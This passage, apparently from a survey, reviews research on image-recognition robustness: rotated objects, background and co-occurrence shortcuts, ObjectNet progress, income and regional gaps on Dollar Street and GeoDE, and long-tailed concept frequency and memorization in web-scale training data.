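To isolate the effect of rotation, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object against an empty background, each upright and in 180 random rotations. EfficientNet, a network that had done well on unusual poses in an earlier comparison, labelled all the pictures. For each object, the researchers kept the upright picture, a rotated one that EfficientNet got right and, where there was one, a rotated one that it got wrong. This left 147 pictures.

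People and models saw one picture at a time and chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. Four of the five image-only networks named every upright object correctly. On rotated objects the best of them, SWAG, scored 70.1%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9%.

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because they fooled a neural network, EfficientNet, which puts other networks at a disadvantage. But even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, SWAG scored 82%, well below the nearly perfect human score. EfficientNet also failed on 14.5% of random poses, so difficult poses were not rare.

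People did much worse when they saw a rotated object for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern. They had less trouble with upright objects. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an object in an odd position takes extra mental steps. They think networks that process a picture in a single pass may lack these steps, although networks and people who saw the objects only briefly made different mistakes.

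Most of the large models that accept both pictures and text also struggled in 2024, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, with 97.7% on rotated objects. So the problem was already solvable, at least for 51 objects with two names to choose from for each. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini's design, size or training data explains its higher score.

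### How a background becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that a classifier relies on because it predicts the label in the training pictures, even though it is not part of the object. Suppose a data set has 1,000 pictures of toasters and 1,000 of drills. Of the toaster pictures, 95% show a kitchen worktop and 5% show a workshop bench, and for the drill pictures these percentages are reversed. A classifier that uses only the surface under the object correctly labels 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures.

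Training encourages this because, early on, any change to the parameters that links worktops with toasters reduces the loss on 95% of the pictures. Worktops also look much the same across pictures, while toasters vary in shape and orientation, so the link may be easier to learn than the appearance of a toaster. Once the classifier confidently labels most worktop pictures "toaster", their loss is small and they have little further influence on the parameters. Only the 100 exceptions still train the classifier to recognise the toaster itself. A test set from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the surface predicts the correct label 95% of the time there too.

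Even a perfect learner would use the background. Suppose the shape of a blurry object makes it ten times as likely to be a drill as a toaster, and the object is on a kitchen worktop. In the training data, a worktop is 19 times as likely with a toaster as with a drill. If shape and surface are independent for each kind of object, the combined odds are 19 to 10 in favour of a toaster, so "toaster" is the best answer for objects from the training population. In a house where people leave drills and toasters on the worktop equally often, the worktop doesn't help to tell them apart, and the best answer is "drill", with a probability of 91%.

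A shortcut can be sound reasoning about one population that someone then applies to another, so it is not simply a fault in the learning method. This is why moving objects to random rooms is a useful test.

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested whether current models still depend on an object's usual company. They first measured how typical each pair of objects was in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories. If a share p(a) of the pictures contains object a, p(b) contains object b and p(a,b) contains both, the typicality score is

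ln[p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a,b).

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero if the objects appear together as often as chance would predict. In an invented set of 10,000 photographs, 100 contain toasters, 500 contain microwaves and 50 contain both. The pair appears ten times as often as chance predicts, so its score is ln 10 / −ln 0.005 = 0.43. If 2,000 of the photographs contain cars and 2 of those also contain a toaster, the score for toaster and car is −0.27.

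Gairola and colleagues compared how well models recognized objects in photographs with the things they usually appear with and in photographs with things they rarely appear with. Every kind of model they tested did worse on the unusual combinations, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. Those photographs could be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects, so the researchers also generated 5,523 realistic scenes in which they controlled which objects appeared together, including pairs that never occur in COCO's training photographs.

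The effect was clearest in DINOv3, a recent general-purpose image network further trained on COCO. On generated scenes with a single object, it scored about 92 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false reports. The score was 88.6 when the scene also included four objects that typically appear with the first, and 48.0 when it included four that typically don't, so clutter alone explains little of the drop.

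In an earlier version of the scenes, people asked to list what they saw named the main object 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% of the time when it was among objects that never appear with it in COCO. DINOv3's figures were 98% and 67%. The generated objects were evidently clear enough to recognise, so the network's failures were largely due to the surrounding objects.

### How far the gap has closed

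The best scores on ObjectNet have risen greatly since 2019. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced an image-text model from Meta that correctly classified 88.2% of the pictures in the 113 shared categories and 79.0% across all 313. It was not trained on ObjectNet and worked from category names alone. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 88.0% and 78.1%. Image models have improved since these results came out in April 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do now.

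Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of around 95%, based on preliminary results from seven annotators. ResNet-152 was 66 points below that, and Perception Encoder is about 7 points below, so models have closed roughly nine tenths of the gap. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Borji notes that the annotators said which objects were present in a scene, which is a different task from choosing one label for it. If an image labelled "banana" also shows a toaster, a person who lists both objects gets credit, while a classifier that answers "toaster" gets none. Wrong labels also limit the score that any person or model can reach.

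The rise since 2019 may also slightly overstate the improvement. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible answers, but users can restrict an image-text model to the 113 relevant names, which rules out many wrong answers. This can't explain most of the 59-point rise, especially as the model also scored 79.0% on the longer list.

This model did no worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, where it scored 85.4%. This comparison is also rough, because ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many similar animal breeds. But in 2019, the classifiers did far worse on ObjectNet even on categories the two datasets shared.

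### Better methods or wider training data

The classifiers that Barbu and colleagues tested were all trained on ImageNet, and six years of better network designs had not narrowed the gap between their ImageNet and ObjectNet scores. All the models that *Perception Encoder* lists with more than 80% on ObjectNet were trained on at least two billion pictures, which suggests that broader data was necessary. A web collection of that size must contain many pictures of chairs lying on their sides, even if people seldom photograph them that way.

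It wasn't sufficient, however. Perception Encoder's three sizes were all based on the same 5.4 billion pictures, but the smallest scored 71.9% on the shared categories, the middle one 84.7% and the largest 88.2%. Size isn't the only difference, because the largest was also given higher-resolution pictures and the two smaller models were trained partly to imitate it. Training methods mattered as well. At the middle size, SigLIP 2 scored 84.4% and the original SigLIP 80.9%, although both used 10 billion pictures. None of these comparisons isolates a single cause, but together they suggest that the web supplied many of the missing cases and that larger models and better training made more use of them.

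More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily weaken shortcuts. Gairola and colleagues found that CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures, did 9.5 points worse when objects appeared with others they don't usually appear with. OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on 2 billion pictures, did 11.0 points worse. If toasters appear beside microwaves throughout the web, a larger sample of the web will contain the same pattern.

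Changing the combinations in the training data had a much larger effect. Gairola and colleagues trained DINOv3 on photographs with cut-out objects pasted in. When the pasted objects were chosen at random, its score on scenes made up entirely of objects that never occur together in COCO rose from 62.6 to 95.0. Making unusual partners more likely raised DINOv3's score only a little further, to 96.1. With the typicality score from the invented example, the formula used for this would make a giraffe about 12 times as likely as a microwave to be pasted next to a toaster.

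This is the clearest evidence that coverage of combinations matters, because the network's design stayed the same. The improvement was much smaller on real photographs, where the gap between typical and atypical partners shrank from 5.5 points to 3.9. The final version had also trained on other scenes from the program that generated the test scenes.

### What a public test set can still measure

Anyone can download ObjectNet, so its pictures could end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues chose a licence that forbids adjusting a model's parameters on the pictures for any reason. They also added a red border one pixel wide to every picture, which testers must remove. The border lets developers recognise a test-set picture if they find one in their training data.

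The border helps only if developers look for it, and cropping one pixel from each side of a picture removes it. A company that collects billions of pictures automatically could train on copies of the test pictures without knowing. The evidence here doesn't show that this happened with the leading models, but a high score alone can't rule it out.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by keeping whichever version scores best. Torralba and Efros called this "creeping overfitting" in 2011. The developers of Perception Encoder used ObjectNet as one of several tests when they compared different amounts of video training data. This is normal practice and within the rules.

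Luck in choosing between versions can't explain much of the rise in accuracy since 2019. With 18,574 pictures and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions with independent errors and keeps the best, its score will be too high by about 0.45 points on average. That is tiny compared with the rise, though it could decide which of two leading models ranks first.

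Torralba and Efros suggested replacing test pictures regularly, or keeping them secret and limiting how often each team can submit a model. Barbu and colleagues designed ObjectNet's largely automatic collection system so that they could gather a new set from time to time. New pictures would deal with both copying and repeated selection.

Whether an object's position is new to a model depends on the model's training data. In 2019, an upside-down chair in a washroom was a good example of an unseen case because the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which had hardly any such pictures. They may be merely uncommon in the data of a model trained on 5.4 billion web pictures. Similarly, Gairola and colleagues call some pairs of objects never-co-occurring, but they checked only COCO's 117,266 training photographs. A toaster next to a giraffe is new to a network trained only on those photographs,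 but CLIP's web training data may include one. Outsiders can check only if the developer has published the training data.

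## Dollar Street: household objects in rich and poor homes

ObjectNet's workers photographed things they already owned, and what people own depends on where they live and how much they earn. A toilet can be a porcelain bowl with a seat, a pan set into the floor for squatting, or a hole in a platform over a pit. A stove can be a glass plate in a worktop, a single gas burner or a heap of charcoal. The English words "toilet" and "stove" cover all of these forms, so a classifier trained only on porcelain bowls and glass plates has a coverage gap.

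Dollar Street is a collection of photographs that can be used to measure such gaps. Gapminder, a Swedish educational foundation, had photographers visit homes around the world and photograph the same list of things in each. Every picture is labeled with the country and the family's monthly income, in dollars adjusted for local prices. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 38,479 pictures from 63 countries and monthly incomes from $27 to $19,671.

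### Six recognition systems in 2019

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six systems on an earlier version of Dollar Street, with 20,455 pictures of 117 kinds of thing from 264 homes. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a research network trained on public data. Each system gave its five most likely labels for a picture, and human judges decided whether any of them matched Dollar Street's label.

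Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500, and the pattern was the same for all six systems. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. It also rose with income within a single country, among the 2,221 pictures from India.

These numbers rest on fewer independent observations than they seem to. Each income group had about 2,372 pictures, but they came from only 30 or so homes, at about 77 pictures per home. Pictures from one home share a photographer, the light and the surroundings. If accuracy is 70%, 2,372 independent pictures give a standard error of 0.9 points. With m pictures per home and a correlation of ρ between results from the same home, the standard error grows by a factor of

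√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For m = 77 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.2. This gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one group and 2.9 points for the difference between two groups, so a 10-point difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. The country figures are much less reliable, because 264 homes in 54 countries is only about five homes per country.

### Why accuracy was lower in poor homes

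DeVries and colleagues looked through examples for causes but did not measure how much each contributed. One cause is that the objects look different. All six systems labelled a picture of soap from a home in Nepal as food, such as cheese, bread or spam. For soap in a British home, the answers included "soap dispenser" and "bathroom accessory".

The setting is another cause. In a home without a bathroom, a toothbrush won't be next to a washbasin, and a classifier that uses the washbasin as a shortcut will miss the toothbrush even if it looks ordinary. Dollar Street can't separate this effect from differences in appearance, because it doesn't show the same objects in other rooms.

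A third cause is how developers find training pictures. The makers of ImageNet and similar collections searched the web for English nouns, which leaves out pictures captioned in other languages. When DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, they got visibly different pictures. Some objects are also missing from the list of search terms. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their version of Dollar Street, such as the calabash, a gourd used as a container. Only 8 were among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

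Collections built from web captions have a similar slant. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captions for pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and cars, from three large English-language data sets and used a language model to infer the country from each caption. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that gave a location, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. More than half of the captions gave no location, so the shares among all the pictures could differ.

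Part of the income gap may come from how the objects are labelled. Dollar Street sometimes labels a thing by its use, so "refrigerator" can mean a clay pot that keeps food cool. Nwatu and colleagues found a straw mat labelled "bed" and, in a home in Malawi, charcoal labelled "toothpaste". A system that answers "charcoal" has recognised the object correctly but is marked wrong. The language model GPT-4o classified about 38% of the labels as not matching the object in the picture, though some of these mismatches may be minor differences in wording.

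Nwatu and colleagues then replaced the names with descriptions of use, much as GRUFF's makers had done for chairs. Matching pictures to phrases like "object used for sleeping" instead of "bed" reduced CLIP's gap between high and low incomes by a median of 6 points. At least for CLIP, a good part of the gap seems to come from the choice of words.

### Paying people for new photographs

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned every picture in *GeoDE* instead of searching the web. They asked more than 4,500 paid workers in Africa, Latin America, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia for pictures of 40 kinds of object, including chairs, stoves and dustbins. A worker could send up to three pictures per request, each of a different object. The pictures had to be new and well lit, with the object unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the frame. They collected 61,940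 pictures, spread roughly evenly across the kinds of object and the regions.

Asking people for photos yields pictures of dull things that few would post online. The stoves in GeoDE, for example, look more used than those in ImageNet. But GeoDE's instructions exclude dim or cluttered photos, and real kitchens are often dim and cluttered. Contributors also needed a suitable phone and had to work through Appen, the company that ran the collection, so GeoDE probably has few homes as poor as the poorest in Dollar Street.

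Wording caused trouble here too. The researchers received few pictures of stoves until they explained that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. That definition leaves out charcoal, which Dollar Street labels "stove" in one home in Togo.

The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 for the whole set. At that price, matching CLIP's 400 million pictures would cost $432 million, so commissioning pictures is practical for tests and for filling known gaps, but hardly for replacing those taken from the web.

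CLIP correctly labelled 85.8% of GeoDE's European pictures and 78.7% of its African ones. Its accuracy for stoves was 95% in Latin America and 67% in East Asia. To check whether chance could explain such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided the pictures into six groups many times. After a strict correction for the number of objects, accuracy for 21 of the 40 objects varied more between regions than chance would explain.

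They also tested GeoDE as training data. They trained one classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures and another after replacing about three quarters of those pictures with GeoDE pictures. Accuracy on 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street rose from 60% to 69%, but accuracy on stoves fell from 89% to 85%, perhaps partly because of the narrow definition.

### Whether progress on ImageNet carried over

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models of varying quality. For each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet, the models gained 1.46 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The accuracy gap between European and African pictures in Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, and reached 17.0 points for the best version of CLIP. Neither larger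 models nor more training data narrowed the gap.

The tripling is less serious than it sounds, partly because weak models can only have small gaps. A model that gets only 10% of the European pictures right, for example, can't have a gap of more than 10 points. Dollar Street's labels may also hold down the African scores, because a better model gains nothing on a "refrigerator" that is really a clay pot. GeoDE should have fewer such labels because its workers were asked to photograph specific objects by name. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in all regions, although the best CLIP model still had a gap of 6.5 points. The evidence that a gap persisted is therefore stronger than the evidence that progress widened it.

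Richards and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures from Dollar Street. Its accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of this gain probably came from learning how Dollar Street pictures are labelled. But the retraining used no GeoDE pictures, and accuracy on GeoDE still rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, while the gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the network could already tell many of these objects apart and mainly needed to learn their names.

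### A hundred billion pictures

A large enough sample of the web might include poor homes without anyone having to look for them. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, using 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as the largest data sets reported before. They compared models trained on the full set with models trained on random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, repeating the 10-billion subset ten times, for instance. Any difference between models of the same size therefore came from the variety of the pictures, not the amount of training.

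The table gives the accuracy of the largest model.

| Task | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Naming objects in GeoDE | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Naming landmarks | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street picture was taken | 40.9% | 46.3% |

The extra data produced a statistically significant gain on culturally varied tests (p = 0.002) but not on the common benchmarks (p = 0.9). Wang and colleagues conclude that this scale is vital for inclusive systems. But the gain was largest for guessing where a picture was taken, and performance on naming household objects improved about as little as performance on ImageNet.

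The income gap also hardly changed. The largest model correctly identified 34.1% of the objects in homes with incomes below $200 a month and 66.1% in homes with incomes above $1,998. This gap was 32 points, compared with 33 with a tenth of the data. For the middle-sized model, the gap grew slightly, from 29.8 to 30.4 points.

Developers usually filter web data for quality before training, commonly by having CLIP compare each picture with its text and discarding pairs with low similarity. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs that had passed such a filter with 5 billion random English pairs. With the filter, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.1% on ImageNet but fell from 50.6% to 48.6% on Dollar Street and from 93.8% to 92.8% on GeoDE.

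Filtering with CLIP lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in the poorest group and 3.4 points in the richest. If the main cause were that CLIP doesn't recognise a charcoal stove as a stove, and so the filter discards such pictures, accuracy should have fallen most in poor homes. Another filter, based on a model that the researchers trained on unfiltered web data, raised accuracy on Dollar Street to 52.9% but lowered it on ImageNet and GeoDE. Filtering can remove useful variety, but its effect depends on the filter and the test, and these results don't show that it mainly harms recognition in poor homes.

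### Captions in 329 languages

*Meta CLIP 2* (2025) addresses the bias towards English. Keeping only English captions discards about 60% of the web's image-text pairs, so researchers at Meta FAIR and three universities trained a model on captions in 329 languages. They limited the number of pictures per concept to stop common things such as cats from crowding out everything else. They set a separate limit for each language so that rare concepts always supplied 6% of the pairs.

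The multilingual model reached 69.0% accuracy on landmarks, compared with 52.8% for a model trained only on English. On Dollar Street it reached 37.9%, compared with 37.2%, and both models scored 93.4% on GeoDE. The multilingual model had also trained on 2.3 times as many examples, but a version without the extra examples still reached 65.8% on landmarks, so most of that gain came from the added languages.

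The difference between landmarks and household objects may be because people all over the world post pictures of their local temple, captioned in their own language, but seldom post pictures of their soap. Searching in more languages can find pictures that an English search would miss, but only if someone has uploaded them.

The gap has not obviously closed since. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well models will do on unfamiliar data, tests image-recognition models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models that did better overall had gained more accuracy in higher-income homes than in lower-income ones. The large multimodal models of 2026 may do better, as Gemini did with rotated objects.

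### People, households and uploaded pictures

In the largest of the three data sets that Basu and colleagues examined, a country's number of pictures correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) and weakly with its population (0.26). But population isn't the obvious standard for every object. The researchers compared pictures of houses with the number of houses in each country and pictures of cars with the number of cars, and each comparison gave a different list of under-represented countries.

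An invented country of a million people shows how much the choice matters. In it, 100,000 households of six people cook on charcoal, and 200,000 households of two cook on electric stoves. The charcoal households have uploaded 1,000 pictures of their stoves and the electric households 19,000. Three developers each collect 1,000 training pictures in strict proportion to a different population. One picks people at random and photographs the stove each of them uses, another picks households, and the third picks uploaded pictures.

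| What the developer samples | Charcoal stoves | Electric stoves |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 |
| Households | 333 | 667 |
| Uploaded pictures | 50 | 950 |

All three samples are representative and include both kinds of stove. But if coverage requires at least 200 pictures of each kind, the sample of uploads does not cover both.

The choice of whether to sample people, households or uploaded pictures affects testing as much as training. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of electric stoves and 60% of charcoal ones. Its accuracy is (0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 95%) = 74% for a random person's stove, 83% for a random household's and 93% for a random uploaded picture, and a company could truthfully advertise any of these figures.

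Averages over Dollar Street also depend on how the pictures are weighted. The version that Nwatu and colleagues used has 4,704 pictures from India and 45 from Canada, so a plain average over pictures gives India about 100 times Canada's weight. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) averages differently, because Dollar Street has many pictures from each of relatively few households. GeoDE gives each region about the same weight, regardless of population.

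The right population depends on what the system is for. A service that searches people's uploaded photographs will mostly process pictures of electric stoves, so the 93% fairly describes its work. For an app that describes a kitchen to blind people, the measure should count people if the app is meant for everyone in the country. If its makers count only current users, they may find few charcoal stoves, partly because people whose stoves the app doesn't recognise have stopped using it.

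## Web-scale training sets: how often an object appears and how well it is recognised

Charcoal stoves are scarce in web collections because the people who cook on them seldom post pictures of them. Other objects are scarce for reasons unrelated to income. People everywhere own ladles and letter openers, but they photograph them less often than they photograph their dogs. A collection of 400 million pictures will still contain some letter openers, but whether it contains enough depends on how many examples a model needs to recognise one.

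In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often thousands of things appear in large training sets and compared the counts with how well models handle those things.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

The researchers started from 27 data sets for testing image models, and listed the category names, the nouns in captions and the nouns in prompts for image generators. After dropping names with fewer than five test examples, they had 4,029 "concepts". Most are objects, but some are scenes, such as an alley, or actions, such as brushing teeth.

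They then searched five training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. A program reduced each caption word to its dictionary form, so that "stoves" counted as "stove", and indexed which captions contained each word. They tagged the pictures with RAM++, a network that assigns names from a list. A picture counted as a match for "stove" only if both its caption and its tags included the word.

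Finally, they compared the counts with the results of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, trained on four of the data sets, and 24 were image generators trained on the fifth.

### A similar gain for every tenfold increase

The CLIP models' average accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points each time the number of matching pictures grew tenfold. This relationship is called log-linear. If f is the number of matching pictures, then

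accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ f,

where b is the gain per tenfold increase. Suppose b is 10 points and a model recognises a concept with 100 pictures 40% of the time. It should reach 50% with 1,000 pictures, 60% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000. Going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as many pictures, and doubling their number adds only 3 points.

The actual gains were about this size. The table shows the accuracy of one CLIP design after training on each of the four data sets.

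| Matching pictures of the concept | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs | 15 million pairs | 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 16% | 21% | 52% |
| 1–10 | 12% | 26% | 25% | 52% |
| 10–100 | 17% | 32% | 30% | 57% |
| 100–1,000 | 27% | 46% | 39% | 61% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39% | 57% | 46% | 71% |

From the second row to the last, accuracy rises by about 9 points per tenfold step with the smallest data set and about 6 with the largest. These figures are averages over many concepts, so accuracy on a single concept can be well above or below them. The image generators showed a similar but weaker trend.

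The differences between the columns are even larger. For concepts with 1 to 10 matching pictures, accuracy was 12% with the smallest data set and 52% with the largest. Much of the improvement probably came from the other pictures, because the model had about the same number of matching pictures of each concept in both cases. For example, a model trained on thousands of pictures of spoons and saucepans has less to learn about ladles.

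Counting errors may also explain some of it. The model trained on 400 million pairs was right 52% of the time about concepts for which the tagger found no matching pictures. It may have worked some of them out from descriptive names such as "red-necked grebe". But Udandarao and colleagues also set a strict threshold for the tagger, accepting that it would miss some pictures, and they warn that low counts are unreliable.

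The curve compares different concepts within one data set and does not track how recognition of a single concept, such as letter openers, changes as pictures of it are added. It is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for a single concept in a growing collection, because the rest of the collection grows as well.

### Similar pictures, synthetic pictures and hard categories

Models may recognise common concepts better only because the training set is more likely to contain near-copies of their test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to test pictures from a 200-million-pair version of the largest data set. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million pairs was much less accurate overall, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions, whose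 mix of concepts was deliberately different from the web's.

Neither control accounts for the possibility that rare concepts are harder to recognise. Many of the rare names belong to bird species and aircraft models, which a classifier must tell apart from dozens of similar ones. Common names such as "cat" and "truck" come partly from a test with only ten possible answers. Averaging over 17 classification tests therefore mixes the effects of frequency and difficulty.

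Within a single test, the link can be much weaker. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) covers only ImageNet's 1,000 categories. CLIP's accuracy on a category depended less on how often it appeared in training than an ordinary classifier's did, and the correlation weakened as the training data grew. Models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs mostly failed by confusing a category with the ones most similar to it. Some of those errors are unavoidable, since ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

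Wen and colleagues trace part of CLIP's advantage to how it trains. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 categories at every step, so the many pictures of common categories push down the scores of rare ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the texts in the same batch, and in their data a batch of 1,024 pairs covered only about 600 categories. When they made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of categories at each step, it became less biased towards common ones, and with subsets of about 100 it also became more accurate.

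Frequency therefore matters, but the slope of the curve probably overstates its effect.

### The same long tail in every collection

In every collection, more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the data set. Mostly the same concepts were common or rare in each collection. The correlation between concept counts in any two of the four CLIP data sets was between 0.63 and 0.97, even though their makers used different sources and filters. Merging several web collections therefore mostly adds pictures of things that were already common.

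Some captions also don't name the objects in the picture. If the only picture of a kneeling chair has the caption "first day in the new job", the model won't learn the name from it. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair mismatched if the caption and the picture had no concept in common. In the largest data set, 5% of pairs were mismatched, or about 22 million. In the one taken from Flickr, where people often describe the occasion and not the objects, 36% were. Checks by hand on 200 pairs from each gave similar figures, 7% and 40.5%.

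### The "Let It Wag!" test

Udandarao and colleagues built a direct test of the long tail, called "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the letter opener and Cassin's finch. Half of these concepts had fewer than 98 matching pictures among the 400 million. For each concept, they collected about 448 new pictures from Flickr and two search engines, using only pictures from after January 2023 so that few would be in existing training sets.

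All 40 CLIP-type models tested did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. In the paper's main text, the gap is up to 20 points, but in its full results the gaps range from 12 to 37 points. One version of OpenAI's original CLIP scored 68% on ImageNet and 38% on "Let It Wag!".

Again, the list and ImageNet differ in more than rarity. The list has many finches, snakes and airliners that look alike, but ImageNet also has similar-looking dog breeds, and it has 1,000 possible answers instead of 290. A fairer comparison would use common species that resemble each other as closely as the rare ones do.

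The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on "Let It Wag!" was smaller for the best models. Among larger models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!". The best model, trained on carefully filtered web data, scored 83% on ImageNet and 72% on "Let It Wag!".

### Why a single rare example can matter

Counting images by object name does not measure the variety among objects that share a name. A million pictures of chairs, for example, may include only ten kneeling chairs. "Chair" and "cup" are among the most frequent concepts, and Udandarao and colleagues list both as examples of broad or ambiguous names.

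Feldman's theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats each category as a mixture of a few common kinds and many rare ones. It assumes that a learner can't reliably label a kind until it has seen an example of it.

In a long-tailed training set, many pictures are the only example of their kind. Some of these kinds will turn up again, such as a kneeling chair, while others won't, such as a chair half melted in a fire. The learner can't tell how common a kind is from one picture, so it can't tell which examples are worth learning.

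The best policy is to learn every training picture that is the only one of its kind. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 training pictures are like this. Half come from kinds with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, and the other half from kinds that will never recur. A model that ignores all 2,000 gets the 1,000 recurring kinds wrong, which adds 1,000/100,000, or one percentage point, to its error rate. Learning the other 1,000 does not reduce accuracy, because nothing like them will appear again.

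Feldman proved a general version:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong).

Here a one-off example is the only training picture of its kind, and τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training pictures, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the pictures are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting all the one-offs wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error rate. With ten equally common categories, guessing would be right a tenth of the time, which reduces the increase to about 7 points.

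Even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15% in this example. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate. Since 17% of the training pictures show a kind that appears only once, about 17% of new pictures should show a kind missing from the training set. Guessing gets a tenth of those right, which leaves about 15% wrong. Memorising rare examples helps with kinds that appeared once, but not with kinds that never appeared.

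In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in real networks. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the pictures, so about 1,400 networks had trained on any given picture and 600 hadn't. If the first group labelled it correctly much more often than the second, the networks had memorised its label instead of inferring it from other pictures.

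About 32% of the training pictures had a difference of at least 30 percentage points. Many of these were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Removing the whole 32% lowered accuracy on new pictures by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of pictures at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of the 1,462 test pictures in these pairs, only one training picture had an effect this large.

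The researchers measured the combined effect of such pairs on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, by removing the training pictures that belonged to them, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so they are weak evidence about rare kinds of object. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and those pairs usually showed similar-looking objects from different sources. On ImageNet, the affected pictures made up 2.9% of the test set, so most test pictures didn't depend much on any single training picture.

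Memorising also has a drawback when many labels are wrong, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out. Web captions are often wrong. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

### Giving rare concepts more weight

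Because the curve is log-linear, each extra picture helps a rare concept more than a common one. At ten points per tenfold increase, a concept with 100 pictures needs only 900 more to gain ten points. Removing 900,000 pictures from a concept that has a million would lower its score by ten points, while adding the same number of pictures to rare concepts could raise 1,000 of them by ten points each. But leaving out pictures of dogs doesn't give developers more pictures of letter openers, so they often show the model the rare pictures they have repeatedly.

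Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, did this without a list of concepts. They had a program sort web pictures into about 50,000 groups by appearance. In one collection, some groups had more than a million pictures and others fewer than 1,000. A group of c pictures then received a share of the training proportional to

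c^α.

With α = 1 the groups keep their natural proportions, and with α = 0 they all count equally. Liang and colleagues used α = 0.2, so a group 1,000 times as large as another supplied only about four times as many training examples (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4).

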